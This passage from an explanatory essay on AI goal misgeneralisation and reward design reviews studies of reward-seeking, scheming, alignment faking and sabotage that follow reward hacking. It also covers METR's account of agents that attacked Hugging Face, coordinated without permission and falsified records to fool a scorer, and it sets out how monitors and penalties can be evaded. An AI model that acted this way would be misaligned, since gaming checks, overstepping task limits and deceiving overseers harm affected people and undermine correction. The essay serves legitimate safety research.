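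Raw success rates can hide this failure, because an agent that isn't looking for the coin will often run into it anyway. The later paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

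Agents were more likely to learn the intended goal when their training levels varied more. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels, agents became much better at going for it, and more randomisation helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), coins spread over the last 20% of each training level were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation. A simulated mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese moved around within a region near the corner during training, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

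In another game, an agent learned something like a love of money. It earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of them were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed what it was already carrying.

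Describing these behaviours as goals could be reading too much into simple habits. To address this, Langosco and colleagues calculate how probable an agent's path is if the agent was pursuing some goal, and how probable it is if the agent was a "device" following fixed rules with no goal. They average each probability over many possible goals or devices. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location had a probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed. For a system that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the figure was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems.

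An agent may not have a single goal even when its behaviour looks goal-directed. The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward each situation would lead to. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin didn't noticeably affect them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it, past the spot the critic valued most, in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

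The agent may not even have had a concept of the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that its internal state did not represent the coin at all. Language models, by contrast, learn about tests, graders and developers from their training text, so they could come to pursue a high score itself.

### Which motives training favours

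*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts AI systems' motives using a *behavioural selection model*. In this model, described in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an AI system contains "cognitive patterns" that produce its actions. Those actions earn scores during training, the scores change the system, and the company eventually deploys some version of it. The patterns most likely to influence the deployed system are those whose actions in training did the most to keep them in the system. Three families of motive could produce such actions about equally well.

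| Motive | What the system wants | What the model predicts when it gets new options |
|---|---|---|
| A "kludge" | Many separate things that led to reward in training, such as pleasing the user | Familiar habits, and little skill at pursuing very unusual strategies |
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or to be the version that developers keep | New ways to get a high score or avoid replacement |
| Scheming | A long-term goal, for which deployment is a means | Attempts to gain power, such as disabling oversight |

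"Fitness" here means getting through training and selection, not reproducing. The intended motive can compete with these three only if it produces nearly as high a score. If cheating sometimes works and developers don't notice, a system that refuses to cheat will score lower than one that cheats.

Redwood Research gives two reasons to expect fitness-seeking. First, a single goal that applies to every task gets reinforced in every task, whereas each part of a kludge gets reinforced only where it is relevant. This would also favour scheming. Second, a schemer has to reason repeatedly that a high score will help with its long-term goal. Because that reasoning never changes what it does in training, it may disappear and leave a system that pursues a high score for its own sake.

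These arguments are plausible, but they don't show how likely fitness-seeking is, and Redwood Research calls it far from certain. A preference for simple goals could also favour a simple intended goal, such as following instructions. The model, according to its restatement, also leaves out how a system's motives might change when the system reflects on them, which could matter more than selection.

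Wanting reward isn't always the best way to survive training either, because some training methods limit how much a single result can change the system. Suppose one action always earns 2 points, while another earns 30 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. A system that wants reward will take the gamble, which earns 3 points on average. But if training counts every score above 2 as 2, the gamble provides only 0.2 points of reinforcement on average. Training then favours a system that takes the certain 2 points, which is what a system that wanted to keep its influence would do.

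Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" that could reveal some of these motives. Developers truthfully offer a system control over its own training in an isolated setting. A system that cares only about its current reward should set it to the maximum, even if developers will then refuse to deploy it. A system that wants to be deployed should behave well. But a reward-seeker may also behave well because it doesn't believe the offer. If developers keep retraining systems that fail, they may end up with systems whose motives are harder to detect.

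### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A model that wants to satisfy its developers will act like one that wants to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its work, as long as the grader rewards what the developers prefer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these two motives by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other's, these preferences were swapped.

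The researchers included two authorities because models tend to assume that authorities agree. In an early trial, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European law on programming style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law and changed its style. When the grader and the leadership openly disagree, a model can't satisfy both.

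The models came from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, a model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
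| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues usually compare such rates by their odds, since a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further. The odds of breaking the promise were higher when the grader rewarded finishing, by a factor of about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late version. The late version had broken its promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so its honesty in the last column seems to have depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

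The best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce a concern with the grader comes from tests of OpenAI models. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their preferences between other authorities changed little. A similar trend appeared when the disagreement was trivial, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. In another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

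The result covers only coding tasks and versions of o3 without safety training, so it doesn't show how common reward-seeking is in the products people use. It also can't distinguish fitness-seekers from schemers, because a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake would perform the same on this test as one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

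*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in coding exercises went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims (summarised in *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny, 2026). When the instructions during training presented the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

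Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising each test and returning the expected answer. The researchers then looked for misbehaviour in other scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system to monitor it. In another, it could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the law.

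Models that learned to cheat misbehaved more in these scenarios, but those with instructions describing cheating as acceptable scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. A natural explanation is that cheating against instructions strengthens a model's general tendency to act badly, while cheating with permission strengthens its tendency to do as it is told. If so, rewarding the same action can reinforce different motives, depending on how the model interprets the action.

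Permission may not always help. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour, so a model may behave well in the usual tests but badly in particular contexts.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give a model the same permission in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favourably, defended this opinion in debate, and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. On a scale where higher scores mean more misbehaviour, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between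 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, all four would score above all five only 1 time in 126.

The model's stated opinion of cheating poorly predicted how cheating would change it. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. Documents did work when they created a new association. A model that had read that reward hackers hold particular ethical views adopted those views after it learned to cheat.

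### The agents that studied their scorer

The most detailed evidence about agents' motives outside a planned experiment comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood to study an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had been testing agents on computer security tasks. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate without permission, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

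Each agent had to use a specified method to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the flags without doing the tasks. They could probably have submitted these flags and passed, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check.

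METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to find answers. This is consistent with the agents caring about their score. An agent that wanted only the flag would have stopped once it had one, and an agent that wanted to do the task as intended would have reported that it was impossible. Instead, these agents put days of effort into passing a check that they wrongly believed the scorer ran.

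Concern for their own scores doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give other agents useful information. They may have done this partly because they had little to lose. Agents that had already seen an illegitimate flag thought the scorer would fail them anyway, and other agents used this argument to recruit them. One agent proposed leaving behind a program to report on the scorer, then deleted its own version minutes before submitting because the program might spoil its result. But METR also found a general inclination to help other agents, and an OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had rewarded collaboration in some cases. The agents most likely had a mixture of motives, closer to a kludge than to a pure desire for reward.

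Many agents also aimed to alter the records of their actions. In the cases METR saw, their written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This is mildly reassuring about their motives, but the agents took part in the attack despite recognising that it was unethical and outside their task.

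### Reading motives from transcripts

Agents' motives are easy to misjudge. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published before METR's findings, described the agents as breaking in to steal solutions. METR's investigators later studied about 1,300 transcripts and judged this a lesser motive. But they had to delegate most of the reading to an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Copies of the same model were about 5% of the agents involved. At least 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records, though the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests.

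The agents may not have been typical either. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and METR studied the ones that used the message board. The investigation did not cover how training had produced their motives.

A sceptic could doubt that written reasoning shows a motive at all, since a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, or mention the grader without acting on the thought. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rate their motivation for a task, then compared the ratings with their effort, performance and choices, because it isn't obvious that such self-reports predict behaviour. Jose and Stastny's model shows that they can be misleading. Saying that an agent "wants" a high score may also describe a pattern that appears only in tasks resembling its training. Højmark and colleagues accept this, and treat reward-seeking as something a model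 does in particular kinds of situation.

*From personas to intentions* argues that ordinary samples of behaviour can't decide between such readings, and recommends two other kinds of evidence. One comes from interventions that make different motives lead to different actions, as the permeable wall did for the CoinRun agent and the invented documents did for o3. The document test doesn't rely on what a model says, but it assumes that the documents change the intended belief and little else. Jose and Stastny's results are a reason for caution about that assumption. They matter less when a model's behaviour follows the grader in both directions, as o3's did, than when its behaviour doesn't change, since the model might never have absorbed the documents.

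Other evidence comes from inside the model. Højmark and colleagues describe work in which Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This suggests the representation affected what the model did, though a model could also use knowledge of a grader to work out what its developers want. Confidence in a motive should be highest when interventions and internal evidence agree, but neither is available for most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident.

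### How these motives compare with evolved drives

The game-playing agents resemble animals in several ways. Running right was easier to learn than finding a coin, and keys turned up more often than opened chests, much as meals come more often than births. Langosco and colleagues also make this comparison. In both cases, pursuit of the proxy continued after it stopped leading to the objective. Placing the coin elsewhere in a few levels allowed training to correct the agent's tendency to run right. Similarly, contraception allows selection to act on differences in how much people want children.

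An unintended drive may also be harmless in some environments. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares some unintended AI preferences to hunger, which natural selection made strong but which people today can usually satisfy cheaply. Such a preference becomes dangerous when the best way to satisfy it is to get around the developers' control.

Language models differ from animals most in what they know. None of our ancestors had a concept of inclusive fitness that selection could have turned into a desire, but a language model can know about its grader before reinforcement learning begins. Training can therefore produce a desire for the score itself, which has no common equivalent in animals. Since no one intended anything by fitness, selection would have nothing further to correct in a person who wanted only inclusive fitness and pursued it well.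 A model that wants only a high score can still fail its developers, because the score is just their attempt to measure what they want.

The permission experiments point to another difference between training and natural selection. A sentence in the instructions changed what models learned from the same rewards for the same cheating. Natural selection has no equivalent, because how a beetle interprets the bottle doesn't change the genes its offspring inherit.

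## Methods for keeping an agent's proxies tied to the true objective

Natural selection can only keep or discard what an animal inherits. Developers can also compare reward functions before using them, limit how far an agent pursues one, and correct the agent afterwards. Each method handles some causes of mismatch between the proxy and the true objective better than others. Testing in varied conditions, for example, helps when the environment changes but does little to stop an agent with access to its own reward signal from tampering with it.

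### Choosing rewards by their results

One simple procedure, based on the optimal reward problem, is to try many reward functions and keep the one whose agent does best by the true objective. Developers then test the chosen function in conditions not used in the search, because a mismatch between the reward and the objective may appear only when conditions change.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) showed that the top-ranked reward function may suit only one kind of learner. The researchers used a version of Singh and colleagues' world of food and water. Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one each for being only hungry, only thirsty, both or neither. They trained agents with 5,196 of these functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. They then repeated this with different settings of the learning program.

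The rankings of reward functions with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A reward function that beat another at 0.99 had only about a 54% chance of beating it at 0.8. One function gave 0.1 points for being fed and not thirsty, and −1 for everything else. Agents trained with it were fed for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at 0.8, but about 13,000 at 0.99. Changing the learning algorithm had similar effects.

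These results make sense if a good reward makes up for the limitations of a particular learner, as the novelty bonus did for the forgetful bird. Developers therefore need to retest the reward when they improve the learner.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, to design a reward for the same task. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards favoured the intended behaviour, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. One participant chose 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The best situation gets the most points, but an agent with this reward does best by drinking forever. It earns a steady 0.3 points per step at the water, whereas on the way to the food it might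 become thirsty and lose a point per step. Most participants thought about how good each situation was, but few mentioned how rewards would add up over time.

Even a small reward for a useful step can cause this problem, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows with a simple model. As an illustration, suppose a robot must stand at a counter to collect a prize worth 100 points, and loses one point for each step it stands there. After collecting the prize, it needs 1,000 steps to get back to the counter, so it earns about 0.1 points per step. If the designer replaces that penalty with a reward of 0.2 points per step, because standing at the counter leads to the prize, the robot earns more by staying there and never collecting the prize, even though it loses one point per step by the true measure.

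### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this design work. In a typical system, the model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains an agent with each, keeps the best, and gives the model the results so it can write improved versions. In one run described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. The resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

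The paper compares six such methods under matched conditions and tests 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the simulated robots and rated whether the robots had completed their tasks. These ratings correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 for a robot arm moving objects, but at only 0.26 for humanoid robots. Nine humanoid agents earned more than 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. An assistive robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

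The panel had only two raters, both from the research team, but that is enough to show that a robot shouldn't press that hard. The search selects rewards by their benchmark score, which is only a proxy for what people want, so a better search could make such failures more common.

*Causal Reward World Models* (2026), which proposes a competing method, estimates how often language models write rewards that agents can exploit. Across 20 tasks for robot hands, 10.4% of the reward functions from a system called Eureka and 4.7% of those from another, URDP, let agents earn high rewards while failing the task. The researchers could identify these cases because they had a separate measure of success. Developers would have more trouble identifying them in tasks without one.

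Developers can also search for conditions that would expose a bad reward. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a program searched for such conditions for a simulated self-driving car and found, among others, a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the car crashed. A simple measure of difficulty rated some of the most useful environments as easy, so a test using only difficult-looking roads could have missed them. However, the program can find only problems that its simulator can produce.

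### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A designer who tests a robot on grass and pavement may forget about ice. *Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, helps an agent deal with conditions that its designer didn't consider. The agent treats its stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It begins with a range of possible true rewards, then asks how likely the designer would have been to write the stated reward if each of them were correct:

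P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the conditions they have in mind. Designers who had only grass and pavement in mind would have written the same reward whether ice was harmless or disastrous. The stated reward therefore doesn't change the robot's initial beliefs about ice.

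Suppose the robot initially assigns a 10% chance to a 100-point penalty for crossing ice and a 90% chance to no penalty. The expected penalty is 10 points, so the robot should take a detour that loses 5. A robot that took the stated reward literally would count no penalty for ice and go straight across.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends this idea by letting a designer write a separate reward for each environment. A program then combines them into a range of likely true rewards. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* adds this inference to its search for revealing environments. With simulated designers, the inferred rewards led to better performance than the stated ones.

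Real designers may be less predictable. In Booth and colleagues' study, far more of the experts' rewards worked in the easy layouts than in the hard ones, which supports the idea that a stated reward may suit only some conditions. But 17% of the experts wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layouts, and an agent that assumed these rewards worked there would draw the wrong conclusions. The agent's initial beliefs also matter. A robot that assigns zero probability to ice being dangerous will still cross it, while one that treats everything unfamiliar as probably dangerous may never make a delivery.

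### When the objective leaves something out

An agent can also cause harm in familiar conditions by pursuing an incomplete objective too far. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a world with several valuable features and limited resources, and an agent whose objective includes only some of those features. It proves that if the agent reaches a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature its objective includes, so the state would not be final.

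Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The site's value is the sum of its scores on these four attributes, and the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The agent's objective includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the agent shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, with all four scores at 5. The agent keeps shifting resources because its objective still rewards more revenue and engagement. These eventually reach about 7.1 each while diversity and well-being fall to 0, leaving a total of about 14.1. Someone who watched only the first part would think the objective was working well.

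A second theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the result can be arbitrarily bad if the minimum level of an omitted feature is low enough. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this doesn't mean people will always end up worse off than they started. If all four scores on the website started at 3, the total would rise from 12 to 14.1, because diversity and well-being can't go below 0. Neth also objects that the theorem's conditions exclude any measure of value with a lower limit, even though proxies can clearly fail when there is such a limit. The theorems therefore give good reason to worry about omitted features, but they don't show that every incomplete objective does more harm than good.

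### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Developers who can't list everything they value can still limit how far training moves an agent from behaviour they already find acceptable. This mainly addresses the danger of pursuing a proxy to an extreme. Laidlaw and colleagues (2025), cited by Neth, study proxies that correlate with true value, and a short calculation shows why staying close to the starting behaviour helps.

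Measure the proxy and the true value on scales where, under the starting behaviour, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is *r*, then

proxy = *r* × value + √(1 − *r*²) × error,

where the error also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and doesn't correlate with value. Suppose training raises the average proxy score by *g*. The average value then rises by at least

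(*g* − *d*√(1 − *r*²)) ÷ *r*,

where *d* measures how much the agent's behaviour has changed. To calculate *d*, divide the new frequency of each situation by its old frequency, subtract 1, and square the result. Then average these squares, using the old frequencies as weights, and take the square root. The formula works because the average error can't rise by more than *d*.

For example, let *r* be 0.9 and suppose the proxy scores follow a normal distribution. If the agent keeps only the better-scoring half of its situations, *d* is 1 and the average score rises by 0.80. By the formula, value then rises by at least 0.40. If the agent keeps only the top 1%, the average score rises by 2.67, but *d* is about 9.95, and value could fall by as much as 1.86. If the errors were also normal, value would rise by 2.4, so an agent that stays close to its old behaviour to avoid the worst case may give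 up a gain.

Developers can apply this idea by subtracting a penalty based on *d* from the agent's reward. But to estimate *r*, they need to know the true value of at least a sample of situations. The penalty also becomes infinite if the agent does anything that never happened under the starting behaviour, which rules out useful inventions as well as harmful ones.

### A penalty that can fail

Developers often train language models with a different penalty, one for departing from the original version, or base model. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that score highly, while the penalty limits how far it moves from the base model. Some such limit is useful because, as *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves, a reward model with a low error on its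 data can still produce an agent that performs much worse than it could have. Training can shift the agent towards situations that were rare in the data, where the reward model may be least accurate.

The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the base model, averaged over the new model's answers. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

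Suppose an answer's score is its value plus an independent error, as in the earlier example of Goodhart's law, and that under the base model the error exceeds any number *t* above 1 with probability 1/*t*². The new model usually behaves like the base model, but it occasionally chooses an answer whose error exceeds *t*.

| Error exceeds | Share of extra extreme answers | Rise in average score | KL divergence | *d* |
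|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 9.9 | 0.26 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 0.04 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 10 | 0.00007 | 5 |

In every row, the average score rises by about 10 but the average value of the answers stays the same. As the extreme answers become rarer and their errors larger, the KL penalty nearly disappears. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 50. A penalty based on *d* would not disappear in this example, although the earlier guarantee doesn't apply because these errors have infinite variance.

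This calculation shows only that a model could escape the penalty. Training may not produce such a model, because it would first have to come across some extremely rare answers. Developers can also cap the scores so that an enormous error brings no more reward than a good answer. But a cap doesn't help if many ordinary-looking answers get moderately inflated scores.

### Correcting the agent over time

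Developers can revise an agent's objective over time, so they don't have to get it right at the start. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) also considers a designer who changes the objective at regular intervals, depending on how resources are currently distributed. It shows that, at least in theory, this can benefit the designer even if the agent makes the least helpful choices its objective allows. The website's designers, for instance, could switch the objective to diversity and well-being whenever these fell below 5. A reviewer's summary of the paper adds that the agent may have to move slowly enough for human corrections to work.

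Correction can in principle deal with any mismatch, including one that nobody predicted. Retraining is much faster than natural selection, because a company can replace every copy of a model as soon as it has a better version. But correction works only if developers can see the error, act before it grows too large, and recover from the harm done in the meantime.

An agent or the system measuring it can hide errors. In the robot experiments, an AI judge scored recordings in which the relevant result was hidden from the camera, and the researchers discovered this only by looking themselves. Repeating a flawed test doesn't expose the errors it misses. Suppose 9% of candidate models have a bad motive that a test reveals and another 1% have one that it doesn't. After developers discard the models that fail, about 1.1% of the remaining models have a bad motive, and further rounds of the same test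 won't reduce that figure. Selection also fails to remove bad drives that don't affect behaviour, as in Ackley and Littman's simulation, but when a drive reduces reproduction, selection acts on that loss directly.

Fixing faults quickly matters because the harm they cause can spread. Suppose the harm from a faulty agent doubles every week and becomes irreversible at 1,000 times its initial level. If developers take four weeks to notice and fix the fault, the harm grows 16-fold, but if they take twelve, it grows about 4,100-fold and can no longer be reversed. A more capable agent may shorten the doubling time, and it can also delay the fix by altering records of what it did, as agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to do.

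Selection and AI development differ most in how they can recover from failure. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell says that evolution "only needs some high functioning offspring for success". A population can fall from 10,000 to 370 and still recover, but a developer can't accept losses on that scale among the people an AI system affects. Failures in AI systems can also happen all at once. If each of a million animals independently has a 1% chance of developing a harmful drive, about 10,000 will have it. If each training run has a 1% chance of producing the drive and a company deploys a million copies from a single run, there is a 99% chance that no copy has it and a 1% chance that they all do.

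For these reasons, correction works best for faults that developers can provoke in a restricted trial. It is a poor substitute for prevention when the first serious failure could be irreversible or the agent can interfere with the next round of training.

### Several drives instead of one

Developers could also give an agent many specialised drives, each with its own cues, as genes do to align brains. An AI system might have separate training and safeguards for protecting people's data, sharing resources and looking after children. A new option that imitates the cue for one drive wouldn't necessarily satisfy the others, and an agent that gained access to one reward signal wouldn't control them all.

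This arrangement's success in animals is encouraging but hard to interpret, because we mostly see the survivors. The amount of trial and error behind it doesn't show that aligning a mind is especially difficult, because evolution solves every design problem that way.

The main danger for an AI system is that its drives may share an error. In the earlier example, three independent drives failed together in only 1 of 1,000 cases. If half of each drive's failures instead came from a common cause that disabled all three, they would fail together in about 5% of cases, fifty times as often. For example, three reward models trained on the same people's judgements could all give high scores to a confident but false answer that those people tend to believe. Adding a fourth reward model trained on the same judgements would barely help.

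Developers can reduce this risk by basing safeguards on different kinds of evidence. One safeguard could measure the force a robot applies, another could use the patient's reports of pain, and a third could inspect the robot's internal activity. Developers would then need to test whether these safeguards fail on the same cases, since being separate programs doesn't make them independent.

Designers also need a rule for combining the drives. The agent that drank forever had rewards related to both hunger and thirst, and failed because of how those rewards were added together. The rule also matters when combining safeguards. If any one of three independent safeguards can block an action, and each wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, together they block about 14% of harmless actions. If all three must flag an action to block it, false alarms become rare, but a harmful action gets through when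 just one safeguard misses it.

### Attaching a drive to a learned concept

A drive aimed at a simple cue, such as the shine of a beetle's wing covers, can attach to the wrong object. A drive aimed at a richer concept might be harder to fool, but a brain has to learn such concepts, and the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent them. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposes that evolution's solution is probably *correlation-guided proxy matching*. The proposed process works like this:

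1. An inborn circuit detects a crude version of the target. Babies, for instance, have a simple face detector that responds to something like a smiley face.
2. Other parts of the brain learn many concepts from experience, including a much more detailed concept of a face.
3. The brain finds the learned concept whose activity best matches the crude circuit's and connects it to the relevant drive.
4. The learned concept keeps improving, so the drive can become more accurate than the circuit that first guided it.

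The crude detector needs only to distinguish its target from the other things the animal encounters. Suppose a duckling sees its mother 20% of the time, and its inborn detector responds 80% of the time when she is in view and 5% of the time when she isn't. The detector's activity then correlates at 0.75 with the duckling's learned concept of its mother. If the duckling sees its siblings 90% of the time when she is there and 60% of the time when she isn't, the detector correlates at only 0.19 with its concept of siblings. The duckling's drive to follow should therefore attach to the mother.

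Imprinting also shows how the process can go wrong. A young bird that meets a person instead of its mother during the critical period may learn to follow the person. The bird can have an excellent concept of that person, but the crude detector has selected the wrong concept. Matching therefore protects against some imitations that appear after the critical period, but it relies heavily on the conditions during that period.

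Cannell wants to use a similar process to make an AI system care about others. The agent would start with a drive for its own empowerment, which would help it learn about the world. In a social environment, it would also learn to predict what other agents want. Developers would use a crude signal to find the agent's concept of what others want and make it the agent's main goal. Cannell acknowledges that this change must be timed carefully, because the agent may not understand others well enough if it comes too soon and may already be powerful and selfish if it comes too late.

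Cannell's proposal is a design sketch, and its most obvious gap is how to compute the crude signal. A program can detect smiles, voices and perhaps dilated pupils, which he suggests are among the cues behind human empathy. But people also smile when embarrassed or trying to please someone, and they can suffer without showing it. The signal also has to work with real people, not only the simulated ones in his tests.

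Cannell suggests a shortcut that wasn't available to evolution. Developers could train agents in a simulated world, use interpretability tools to find the part of an agent's neural network that represents what others want, and build that part into the next agent as its crude detector. This might avoid the need to write a detector by hand. However, the developers would first have to identify the right concept themselves, and a circuit that detects the wishes of simulated characters might not detect those of people.

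Even a good signal could select a neighbouring concept, such as "this person looks pleased" instead of "this person is getting what they want". If the two nearly always go together during training, their correlations with the signal will be almost the same. The CoinRun agent had a similar problem, and moving the coin in a few training levels helped a great deal. So developers would probably need to include training cases where people look pleased but aren't getting what they want, and make sure the crude signal distinguishes these cases from ones where they are.

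## Making human empowerment the AI's objective

Developers who choose a reward by its results, or attach a drive to a learned concept, still need some information about what people want. Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that an AI could do without most of this information, and that a safe AI "simply needs to empower us." If control over the future serves almost any long-term goal, an AI could help people by giving them more control, without learning what they plan to do with it.

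Making human empowerment the AI's objective is appealing because the AI wouldn't have to guess which plan a person prefers. The banker, for example, may want to buy a vineyard, pay for her nephew's education or retire early. More money, better health and wider knowledge would help with all three, so an AI that provided them couldn't pursue the wrong plan by mistake.

### The four-part argument

Cannell supports the proposal with an argument about how similar a helpful AI and a selfish one would be. He says that at least one of these statements must be true:

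1. In realistic environments, agents with different goals do not converge on seeking empowerment.
2. An approximate drive for empowerment is not useful for building a highly general AI.
3. Such an AI will not learn models of itself and others.
4. An altruistic AI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximises.

He finds the first three hard to believe, which leaves the fourth. Both AIs would predict possible futures and estimate how much control someone has in each. The selfish AI would look for itself in those futures, while the altruistic AI would look for people. Research on one would therefore also help with the other.

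A commenter on the essay objects that all four statements could be false. This seems right, because even if the first three are false, the two AIs could differ in other ways. A selfish AI seeks power to achieve some final goal, which determines when it should stop gathering power and start using it. An altruistic AI's final goal is people's power, and only the people know what that power is for. For example, a farmer clearing land knows when to start planting, but a manager told only to increase the farmer's options might keep clearing land forever.

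An altruistic AI also has to work out who counts as a person and what gives that person more control. Another commenter asks how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. We have plenty of examples of people helping people, but we can't tell from them how to apply the idea of empowerment to very unfamiliar cases.

Cannell accepts that the fourth statement, even if true, has a worrying consequence. An altruistic AI would probably begin by gaining power for itself, because a more powerful AI can do more for people later. A selfish AI would begin the same way, so people would have trouble telling the two apart by their words or actions. He suggests testing AIs in simulated worlds and inspecting their internal workings.

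### Helpers that open doors and block corridors

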